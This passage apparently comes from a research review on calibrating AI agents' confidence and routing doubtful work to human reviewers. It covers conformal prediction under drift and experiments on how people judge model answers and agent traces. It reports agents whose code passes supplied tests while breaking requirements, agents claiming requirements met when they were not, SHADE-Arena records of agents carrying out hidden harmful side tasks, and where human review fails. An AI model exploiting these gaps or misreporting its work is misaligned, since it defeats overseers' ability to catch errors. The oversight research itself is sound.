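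An update can also change the success rate. In *MICE for CATs*, the utilities at low stakes imply that about 42% of Llama3-8B's calls were right, compared with 32% for its successor, Llama3.1-8B. The calibration error of the raw confidence rose from 0.184 to 0.229. If the signal were otherwise unchanged, a calibrated confidence of 0.60 for the older model would correspond to 0.49 for the newer one. At medium stakes, where the threshold is 0.5, the software should stop a call it would previously have executed. The paper fits a separate classifier for each model, so it doesn't show how the classifier fitted to Llama3-8B would have performed on Llama3.1-8B.

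A correction fitted to an older model can do harm when applied to a better one. In Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's experiment, subtracting 20 points would roughly correct the scores Claude Opus 4.8 gave its own work. Claude Opus 5's scores for its own work were usually more than 10 points too low already, and the same subtraction would leave them more than 30 points too low.

Labelled runs are costly and go out of date as agents, models and tools change, which King and colleagues give as a reason to avoid fitted calibrators altogether. Where automatic checks exist, a cheaper precaution is to rerun a fixed set of tasks after each update. With 100 tasks, the new success rate has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large change. Checking whether confidence scores still rank successes above failures takes more tasks. In the experiment on SWE-bench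 Pro, the AUROC from 100 tasks was uncertain by about 0.12 either way, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 could easily go unnoticed.

### When the conformal guarantee lapses

The conformal guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, so that a new case's score is equally likely to take any rank. If the new tasks are harder, high scores become more likely, and the right option falls outside the set more often than the target error rate.

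Suppose a robot has 400 calibration cases, 300 with clear instructions and 100 with vague ones. Its cutoff keeps the right option in the prediction set for 95% of the clear cases and 55% of the vague ones, for an overall coverage of 85%. If three quarters of the instructions in use are vague, coverage drops to 65%. The prediction sets don't show this drop, because a set containing only a wrong option looks the same as one containing only the right option. The stricter cutoff that Ren and colleagues use also assumes that tasks in use come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

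The agent's own actions can also break exchangeability. Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole runs, which handles this problem within a run but not when effects carry over to later runs. For example, if a robot leaves objects in unusual places, later tasks start from scenes that aren't in the calibration data.

A new language model also needs a new cutoff, because the scores come from the model's probabilities. The old labels are only partly reusable, because they mark which of the listed options is correct and the new model may write different options for the same scene.

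Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a known change in the mix of cases. It weights each calibration case by how much more common its kind is in use than in the calibration data. In the example, each clear case gets a weight of 1/3 and each vague one a weight of 3, so the vague cases make up three quarters of the total. The cutoff is then roughly the score below which 85% of the total weight lies. (The exact method also sets aside some weight for the new case.)

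This restores the 85% on average if the weights are correct and the scores within each kind of case haven't changed. It can't help with a kind of task missing from the calibration data, or with a new model. The result is also less precise, because the 100 vague cases now count for most of it. The 400 weighted cases give about as much precision as 171 equally weighted ones.

Online versions make no assumption about how cases change. They adjust the allowed error rate after every case:

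eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + γ · (e − mₜ)

where e is the target error rate, eₜ the rate used for case t, γ the step size, and mₜ is 1 if the set missed the right option and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.15 and a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the allowed rate by 0.0425, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises it by 0.0075. If the rate falls to 0 or below, the set includes every option and can't miss. If it reaches 1, the set is empty and must miss. The rate therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the adjustments over T cases shows that the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

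(1 + γ) / (γT)

With a step size of 0.05, this is 2 percentage points after 1,000 cases but 21 points after 100, so the guarantee is weak for the early cases. It also covers only the average, so a robot could miss the right option in 30% of cases one day and in none the next and still meet a 15% target.

The online method also needs feedback after each case on whether the set contained the right option. When the robot asks for help, the person's answer provides it. When the robot acts alone, any wrong action goes ahead without review, so someone has to check afterwards. If nobody does and the software assumes the set contained the right option, the allowed error rate keeps rising, the sets shrink, and the robot asks for help less and less often.

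## What people do when confidence is shown to them

Showing confidence to a person who reviews an agent's proposals helps if they then accept more of the right ones or reject more of the wrong ones. If acceptance rises or falls equally for both, the display has only changed how much the person trusts the agent. Most experiments on this used a model's answers to questions, so they are indirect evidence about an agent's actions. The test closest to actions used proposed code.

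### Judging an answer by its explanation

Chatbot users normally see only text and have to judge from it how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people do this. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers computed from token probabilities.

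| Model and questions | AUROC, model's confidence | AUROC, people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, while the models' token probabilities separated them fairly well. People's estimates were also much worse calibrated than the models' confidence and, on the multiple-choice questions, mostly too high. With GPT-3.5, the expected calibration error (ECE) of people's estimates was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

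The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much people overestimate the models. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them. The same trust would be less excessive on an ordinary mix with fewer hard questions.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. People's estimates rose with the certainty of the wording and with length, from a bare statement of certainty to a short explanation to a long one. The extra text did not help people spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements.

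An unjustified "I am sure" can lead people to trust a wrong answer. According to Steyvers and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested such phrases in a simulated trivia task without real model outputs.

To estimate the effect of honest wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the wording matched the model's confidence. With cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, if the model's confidence on a question was 0.3, they kept only the estimates of people who had read "I am not sure". For all three models, people's estimates in these trials were better calibrated and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than their estimates with ordinary explanations. Matched wording thus seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, not just make them more cautious. However, this was a simulation. The participants had seen wording that was unrelated to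 the model's confidence, and people who saw only matched wording might rely on it more.

Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and matched wording did not make those answers more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is probably wrong doesn't help someone who has no better one. Reviewing an agent's actions is different, because stopping a wrong payment is useful even if the reviewer doesn't know the right amount.

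### Highlighting doubtful words

Software can also colour the words the model was least sure of, without changing the wording. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested this with 400 people, who answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered first alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the logic questions was right.

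One group saw tokens with a probability below about 0.37 in red and other tokens below about 0.61 in pink. Another saw a fixed reminder to verify the advice. A third received reasoning that implied an answer without stating it, and a control group received the plain advice. The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Advice counts as good if following it would have corrected the answer.

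| Advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 55% |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% |
| With a reminder | 71% | 56% | 63.5% |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 63% | 60.5% |

Highlighting mostly made people trust the advice less. They rejected bad advice more often, by 18 percentage points, but also followed good advice less often, by 14 points, though the second change was not statistically significant. Their confidence in their answers also rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they had decided correctly.

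The reminder was the only addition with which people followed good advice more often and bad advice less often. Bo and colleagues compare the groups by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice. This ratio was 1.17 for plain advice, 1.35 with highlighting and 1.62 with the reminder. The reminder's improvement was the only significant result (p = 0.04) among twelve such comparisons across both tasks, so it could be due to chance.

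The ratio also determines when a reviewer with these rates is useful. Suppose half of an agent's proposals are right, and accepting a right one gains 1. The reviewer's decisions then bring a net gain only if accepting a wrong one loses less than the ratio, which is 1.17 with plain advice and 1.35 with highlighting. If it loses more, rejecting every proposal would be better. The rates come from hard logic questions, so reviewers of clicks or commands may do better.

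### One figure, several claims or single words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three ways of displaying uncertainty in a longer answer. The 192 participants, 48 in each of four groups, answered eight medical questions with two possible answers each. For each question, they first read a response from GPT-4o-mini and could then open links or search the web before deciding. The model's responses were right on four of the eight questions.

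The first display was a bar with a single uncertainty number for the whole response. The second was a diagram that split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own number. The third shaded improbable words in red.

| Display | Agreed with right responses | Agreed with wrong responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One figure | 77% | 55% | 62% |
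| Diagram of claims | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Shading made people agree more often with both right and wrong responses, so it increased their trust without helping them tell the two apart. (The paper's table and text differ by up to about five points on these rates, but both show the same pattern.) The other two displays did not change agreement significantly, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers.

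None of the displays improved accuracy in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who recognised a wrong response also knew the right answer, whereas participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues could recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Accuracy would therefore have risen if the displays had noticeably helped people recognise errors. Poor uncertainty figures may explain why they did not, because Villavicencio and colleagues did not select responses for the quality of these figures, and models often remain overconfident when they are wrong.

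People who saw the diagram searched the web to check the response on 25% of questions, compared with 34% without a display. They searched more often when the response was wrong (34%) than when it was right (16%), but these searches did not lead to more accurate answers.

Both experiments highlighted improbable words, yet highlighting lowered reliance in one and raised agreement in the other. Bo and colleagues' participants had settled on an answer before they saw the advice, and fixed cutoffs determined which words were coloured. In the medical experiment, people saw the response first and could raise the cutoff until most of the text looked free of doubt. Neither experiment tested which of these differences matters. The three medical displays are also hard to compare because each used a different method to calculate uncertainty, so a difference in results between the bar and the shading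 may come from the method and not from the format.

The wording of an expression of uncertainty can also affect how people respond to it. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal expression of uncertainty was less effective.

### Numbers and feedback

In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) tested numerical confidence with 181 people. Each person answered 60 multiple-choice questions, with a language model's answer shown for each question and feedback given after it. About 20 people saw each version of the display. In the versions based on Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, the confidence number came from prompting the model, from a copy of it trained on graded answers, or from a random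 generator.

With the trained version, people agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high. When the numbers were random, agreement hardly depended on them, and the feedback may have helped people notice that they were meaningless. People can therefore tell informative confidence from uninformative confidence, but this did not clearly improve their accuracy, which was similar on average across versions. The largest gains went to the people who did worst. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary, and 20 people per version are too few to detect a modest improvement.

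Participants also used the numbers in different ways. One became very sceptical below 50%, another usually accepted any answer above 45%, and a third said they didn't really rely on the confidence. Cutoffs like the first two work badly if the displayed numbers are too high or too low, unless people learn to adjust their cutoffs.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this kind of learning with 200 people and a simulated AI. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots for a second, saw which colour the AI chose as more numerous and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They then learned whether their judgment was correct. The colours were equally numerous, so only the AI's confidence could help. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence was reasonably scaled, too high, too low or reversed, depending on the group. The table gives the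 share of correct judgments.

| Simulated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Overconfidence at first led people to accept more wrong answers. In the first ten trials, they accepted 62% of the wrong answers from the overconfident AI, compared with 48% from the standard one. By the last ten trials, these figures had fallen to 19% and 18%. People had also become better at accepting right answers, and accepted about nine in ten from each AI.

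Li and Steyvers model the learning as a correction that each person applies to the displayed confidence c:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · ln(c / (1 − c))

where v is the probability the person assigns to the AI being right, b is their general trust and w is their sensitivity to the confidence. This is Platt scaling applied to the log-odds of the confidence, with people adjusting b and w after each trial. If g is 1 when the AI was right and 0 when it was wrong, then b changes by a learning rate times (g − v), and w changes by a learning rate times (g − v) · ln(c / (1 − c)).

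On average, people started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they read a displayed 90% as about 89%. If the AI is then wrong and both learning rates are 0.1, b falls to 0.51 and w to 0.49, and the person will read the next 90% as about 83%. In the fitted model, the learning rates differ between people and depend on whether the AI was right.

Participants found reversed confidence much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% were right on at most 60% of the later trials, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups. Real scores can also be reversed, as GPT-5.4's perplexity score was on Mind2Web. Many people shown that score might never learn to interpret it in reverse.

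### Better-calibrated trust and better decisions

Other experiments with displayed confidence also differ in their results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that showing confidence significantly improved people's performance. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, showing low confidence reduced trust in the system and agreement with it, and made diagnosis take longer, while high confidence raised trust slightly. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 survey in which displayed confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve joint decisions.

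These results can all be true if people differ in how much they can add to the model's answers. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its high-confidence answers and 40% of its low-confidence ones, with equal numbers of each. Someone who always follows it is right 60% of the time. A person who would be right only 30% of the time alone, on either kind of question, can't beat that 60% even if they understand the confidence perfectly. A person who would be right on 60% of the low-confidence questions can answer those alone and reach 70% overall. Participants in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues resembled the person who can't improve on the model, since they did worse than the model when they overruled it.

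Showing people something they can check may help more than showing confidence alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people who answered questions together with an AI. Confidence did not strongly predict when they switched answers, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Highlighting in proposed code

A code completion is more like a proposed action than an exam answer is, because a programmer can accept, change or delete it before it runs. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks with completions from Codex, an older OpenAI model. Every completion contained errors. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to edit.

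Vasconcelos and colleagues found the likely edits by having six other programmers correct each completion, then marking every token that at least four of them had changed. They set the cutoff for improbable tokens at a probability of 0.694 so that both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total.

The two methods highlighted very different parts of the code. In one task, the program had to write a number in base 7, and the completion wrongly added a "0" to every result. The method that highlights likely edits marked only that "0", while the one that highlights improbable tokens marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return". As with shell commands, an improbable token is not necessarily wrong.

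| Highlighting | Average time (limit 10 minutes) | Tests passed | Characters added | Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 min | 38.3% | 149 | – |
| Improbable tokens | 9.58 min | 30.0% | 122 | 2.93 |
| Likely edits | 8.61 min | 50.0% | 92 | 3.92 |

Highlighting improbable tokens brought no measurable benefit. With likely edits highlighted, programmers were significantly faster than with improbable tokens highlighted and added significantly less code than without highlights. The differences in tests passed were not statistically significant. The time limit makes these results harder to interpret, because it cut off 70% of attempts in each of two conditions and 44% in the third.

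The edits also became more targeted. Programmers changed or removed 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlighting. The overall rates imply that they changed about 13% of the remaining tokens either way, so the highlights drew attention to the suspect code without making people distrust the rest. When improbable tokens were highlighted instead, programmers changed 26% of them, only slightly more than the 23% they changed without highlighting.

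The experiment was a best case for highlighting likely edits, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same code. For new code, software would have to predict edits from records of past edits, which the experiment did not test. The experiment also could not test whether highlights help people accept correct code, because none of the completions was fully correct.

Highlights may also encourage people to stop too early. In the base 7 task, deleting the highlighted "0" made the program pass every test provided, but it still failed on a case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with that highlight submitted code with this flaw, after 6.8 minutes on average. In the other two conditions, three of ten did so after an average of 9.1 minutes, and two of eleven after 7.5 minutes. The numbers are too small to tell whether the highlight caused the earlier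 submissions.

In interviews, the programmers preferred shading to exact probabilities. They generally disliked a single score for the whole completion because it didn't help them find errors, but such a score may still help someone decide whether to review a patch.

### Confidence beside an agent's action

A limited search of preprints found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that displayed a confidence beside an agent's proposed action and measured which actions people accepted. There is some demand for such a display. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that operates user interfaces and pauses when the user has a choice to make. One participant wanted to see the agent's confidence in its suggested options, to help decide when to interrupt it and explore the interface alone. People may also need an external cue because their own confidence can stay the same when their performance changes. In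 *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), the 36 people who oversaw agents felt about equally confident across tasks, although the rate at which they caught defects varied substantially.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for user studies to compare confidence shown as numbers, as categories such as high and low, and through signals such as a clarifying question from the agent. It also suggests testing whether reliability figures based on an agent's measured behaviour calibrate people's trust better than the agent's stated confidence does.

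People would probably learn less from an agent's confidence than from that of the simulated AI in the dot experiment. The simulated AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99, so an ideal reader could judge 97% of the answers correctly. The Critic Experience Bank's AUROC on Mind2Web was only about 0.70. At that level, an ideal reader could judge only about 64% of proposals correctly, assuming that half are right and that the scores of right and wrong proposals follow bell curves of equal width.

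Reviewers of an agent's actions would also get less feedback than people in the dot experiment, who learned after every judgment whether the AI had been right. Reviewers can often see what happens after they accept an action, but they usually can't find out whether a rejected action would have worked. Those who start out too distrustful may therefore stay that way.

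## Sending low-confidence work to a person

Software can use a proposal's confidence to decide whether a reviewer sees it, instead of showing the confidence to the reviewer. The simulated reviewer on Mind2Web never made a mistake, but real reviewers miss errors and sometimes reject good work, so the benefit depends on how well they judge the specific cases the software sends them.

### A thousand proposals

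Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 800 are right. The software sends a reviewer the 300 with the lowest confidence, which include 140 of the 200 wrong ones. (A score with only two levels that split the proposals this way would have an AUROC of 0.75, slightly better than the Critic Experience Bank's 0.70 on Mind2Web.) The reviewer spends three minutes on each of the 300, fixes 60% of the wrong ones among them and introduces errors into 5% of the right ones, for example by changing a correct amount.

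| Proposals referred | Reviewer | Repaired | Spoiled | Right in the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 800 | 0 hours |
| 300 with lowest confidence | repairs 60%, spoils 5% | 84 | 8 | 876 | 15 hours |
| 300 at random | repairs 60%, spoils 5% | 36 | 12 | 824 | 15 hours |
| All 1,000 | repairs 60%, spoils 5% | 120 | 40 | 880 | 50 hours |
| 300 with lowest confidence | repairs 20%, spoils 25% | 28 | 40 | 788 | 15 hours |

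Choosing proposals for review at random produces about a third of the gain for the same 15 hours. Reviewing everything takes 35 more hours and adds only four correct outcomes, because the other 700 proposals are mostly correct already and the reviewer introduces nearly as many errors as they fix. In the last row, the referred cases are too hard for the reviewer, and the result is worse than with no review.

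If the referred cases include W wrong proposals and R right ones, and the reviewer repairs a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share d of the right ones, then

gain = f·W − d·R

The number of correct decisions gained by referral equals the number of referred cases multiplied by the difference between the reviewer's accuracy and the agent's on those cases. The agent is right on 53% of the 300 referred cases, while the better reviewer ends up right on 79% and the weaker one on 49%. The reviewers' accuracy on ordinary proposals doesn't affect the gain.

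The same reasoning gives a threshold. A review of a proposal with calibrated confidence c repairs it with probability f(1 − c) and spoils it with probability d·c. If a review costs k, measured as a share of the value of turning a wrong outcome into a right one, it is worthwhile when

c < (f − k) / (f + d)

For the better reviewer, the threshold is 0.92 if reviews are free and 0.77 if k is 0.1. For the weaker one it is at most 0.44. (The formula assumes that f and d are the same at every level of confidence.)

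Often the reviewer can only approve an action or stop it. Review is then useful only if it does better than both executing every action and blocking every action. Suppose a right action gains 1, a wrong one loses 2, and the better reviewer stops the same 84 wrong proposals and 8 right ones. Compared with executing all 300 proposals, review gains 84 × 2 − 8 = 160, while blocking all 300, of which 140 are wrong and 160 are right, gains 140 × 2 − 160 = 120. If a wrong action loses 9, review gains 748 and blocking gains 1,100, so the software should block these proposals without review.

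### Dividing questions between people and a model

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do on cases where a model is unsure. The tasks were questions on knowledge, reasoning and long texts, and records of AI assistants that might be deceiving their users. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence, which the researchers corrected with isotonic regression. About 420 crowdworkers answered the same questions without seeing the model's answers, and could search the web.

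Xu and colleagues then took the items with the lowest confidence in each collection, usually the bottom tenth. The model got 46 of the 122 such items in the test right. Another group of people answered these items after seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

| Who answered | Model right (46 items) | Model wrong (76 items) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
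| People who saw two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |

People working alone were less accurate than the model even on the items where its confidence was lowest. Replacing its answers with theirs would have corrected about 15 items and made 26 correct ones wrong. In the formula above, f is 0.193 and d is 0.565, so a referral improves accuracy only when the model's chance of being right is below about 25%, and on these items it averaged 38%. When people could see the two answers, they corrected about 19 items and made 18 wrong, which left them about as accurate as the model.

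Two thirds of this improvement came from items the model already had right. People's accuracy rose by a statistically significant 17.4 percentage points on those items, and by 5.3 points on items the model had wrong, which could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to overreliance. When the model was wrong, people still adopted one of its suggestions in 61% of cases, and were then right only 22% of the time. But showing the answers did not make people less accurate on these items, and the gap of about 12 points between the two gains is uncertain by about 14 points either way. It is safer to conclude that the suggestions gave little help on the items where people most needed it.

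On the full test set of 952 items, the model alone was right on 68.9% and the majority vote of three people was right on 49.9%. The best of three routing rules reached 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers than the model alone. The experiment was far too small to confirm a difference of that size. Even perfect routing could have added only 8.9 percentage points, because people were rarely right where the model was wrong.

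The model's confidence also ranked cases poorly on the deception tasks, which are the closest to supervising an agent. The reader of each record had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Across 306 records, the model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance.

One of these collections, SHADE-Arena, contains records of agents that may have carried out a harmful side task while doing their official one. The model was right on 57.8% of the records tested, and the majority answer among people was right on 42.2%. Answering "suspicious" every time would have done better than either, since 71 of the 106 records in the collection (67%) contained a successful side task. People and the model disagreed on 60% of the records, which Xu and colleagues see as a great opportunity to combine them. But on a yes-or-no question, one side is right in every disagreement.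 Perfectly routing each record to whichever side is right would score about 80% here, but it would score 75% even if both sides answered by flipping a coin.

The examples from another collection, Hidden Agenda, are more promising. People noticed when an assistant coaxed a user into giving away an email address, while the model detected suspicious links. A rule could send cases to people by type instead of confidence, though only a handful of records support this division.

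The participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected many more of the model's errors on the science questions. A later or larger model could also change the result in either direction.

### Checks that miss the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python on work that looked finished. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

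In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a club member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The table shows how far participants got on the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded result.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
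| A check aimed at a risk in the task's requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Defect recognised | 30 |
| Defect repaired | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28, or 39%. By the paper's own count, they produced the evidence that would have exposed a defect in about half of the tasks, although its conclusion says they "never produced" it. Participants most often missed a defect because they checked something that could not have revealed it, for example by asking the agent to check its own code. Five times, output that revealed the defect was on the screen, but the participant did not recognize what it meant.

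Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying the defects they had left unrepaired. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unrepaired defect. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they had repaired the defect and 4.12 when they had not. A system that asks reviewers how sure they are, and sends doubtful verdicts to a colleague, would therefore have caught few of these errors. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.14 for repaired defects and 3.49 for the others. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, although part of that difference is the time it takes to make a repair.

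Reviewers may look harder when something has just gone wrong. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the effect is real, good ranking would both send reviewers more of the errors and make them more likely to catch each one. In the example of 1,000 proposals, 47% of the referred cases are wrong, compared with 20% of a random selection, so the reviewer would see fewer long runs of correct work. The experiment did not test whether a low-confidence flag has the same effect as a failed test.

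### Reading the agent's record

A reviewer can also examine how the agent reached its result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface to a web-browsing agent. The interface displays a trace, which lists the agent's steps with explanations and screenshots.

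In the first study, participants found the trace long and tiring to read, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. One task was to compare the prices of annual passes and day tickets at an aquarium. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The second study compared shorter displays. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried out each step correctly.

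For the final study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace, with links to the relevant steps and a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met. Participants judged eight answers, half of which were wrong. They saw four with the ordinary trace and four with the new display.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
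| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display did not help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from right answers that people no longer rejected. When people caught an error, they took about 40 seconds less with the new display.

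A more worrying change was that people using the ordinary trace were less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the new display. The green ticks are a plausible cause, because they repeated the agent's claims even when those were false. There were 11 wrong acceptances per display, so the size of the change is very uncertain, but a display that makes checking easier can evidently also make a mistaken approval feel safer.

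### Choosing what to refer

The main argument for selective referral is that people can't check everything with equal care. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that every referral uses up. Its results come from a model, not from experiments with people, but the example of 1,000 proposals shows how attention could run out. Suppose the software refers 600 proposals instead of 300. The reviewer sees 40 more wrong proposals, but tires and repairs only 40% of errors instead of 60%. The gain from review falls from 76 right outcomes to 51.

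Choosing better which work to review can save a good deal of this attention. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a method that searches for the policy that requires the least human review for an agent and its reviewers together to reach a set level of reliability. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from that paper in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone. To reach the same target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks.

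The case against relying on an agent's own confidence is that it may not get better at separating successes from failures as agents improve. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measured 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, asking each for its confidence after every task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination, the ability to separate successes from failures, generally improved on simulated customer service. It did not improve on GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models were worse.

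The paper's alternative is to measure reliability from the agent's behaviour, which could guide referral without any statement from the agent, but this is still untested. In the earlier tool-call example, 95% of the calendar calls and 65% of the payments were right. Referring every payment would send half of the calls to a person and catch 35 of every 40 errors. To refer only the doubtful payments, the software would still need information about each one.

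*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also argues that agents need to be more reliable when they act alone than when a person approves their output. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes. But if all of its failures were like the silent defects in the coding experiment and a reviewer missed 61% of them, about 6% of all tasks would still go wrong after a full review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs cannot reliably catch such errors and that people need to supervise agents while they work. That would favour referring single steps rather than finished results, but it would interrupt people much more often.

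None of these experiments gave people only the agent's lowest-confidence actions and measured the errors they caught. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so their error rates may not carry over to someone's daily work. A team that uses referral can estimate f and d itself by mixing some proposals with known outcomes into the reviewer's queue. It can also check a random sample of the proposals that went ahead to estimate how many errors the threshold lets through. In the example, a sample of 100 from the 700 unreviewed proposals would include about nine wrong ones.
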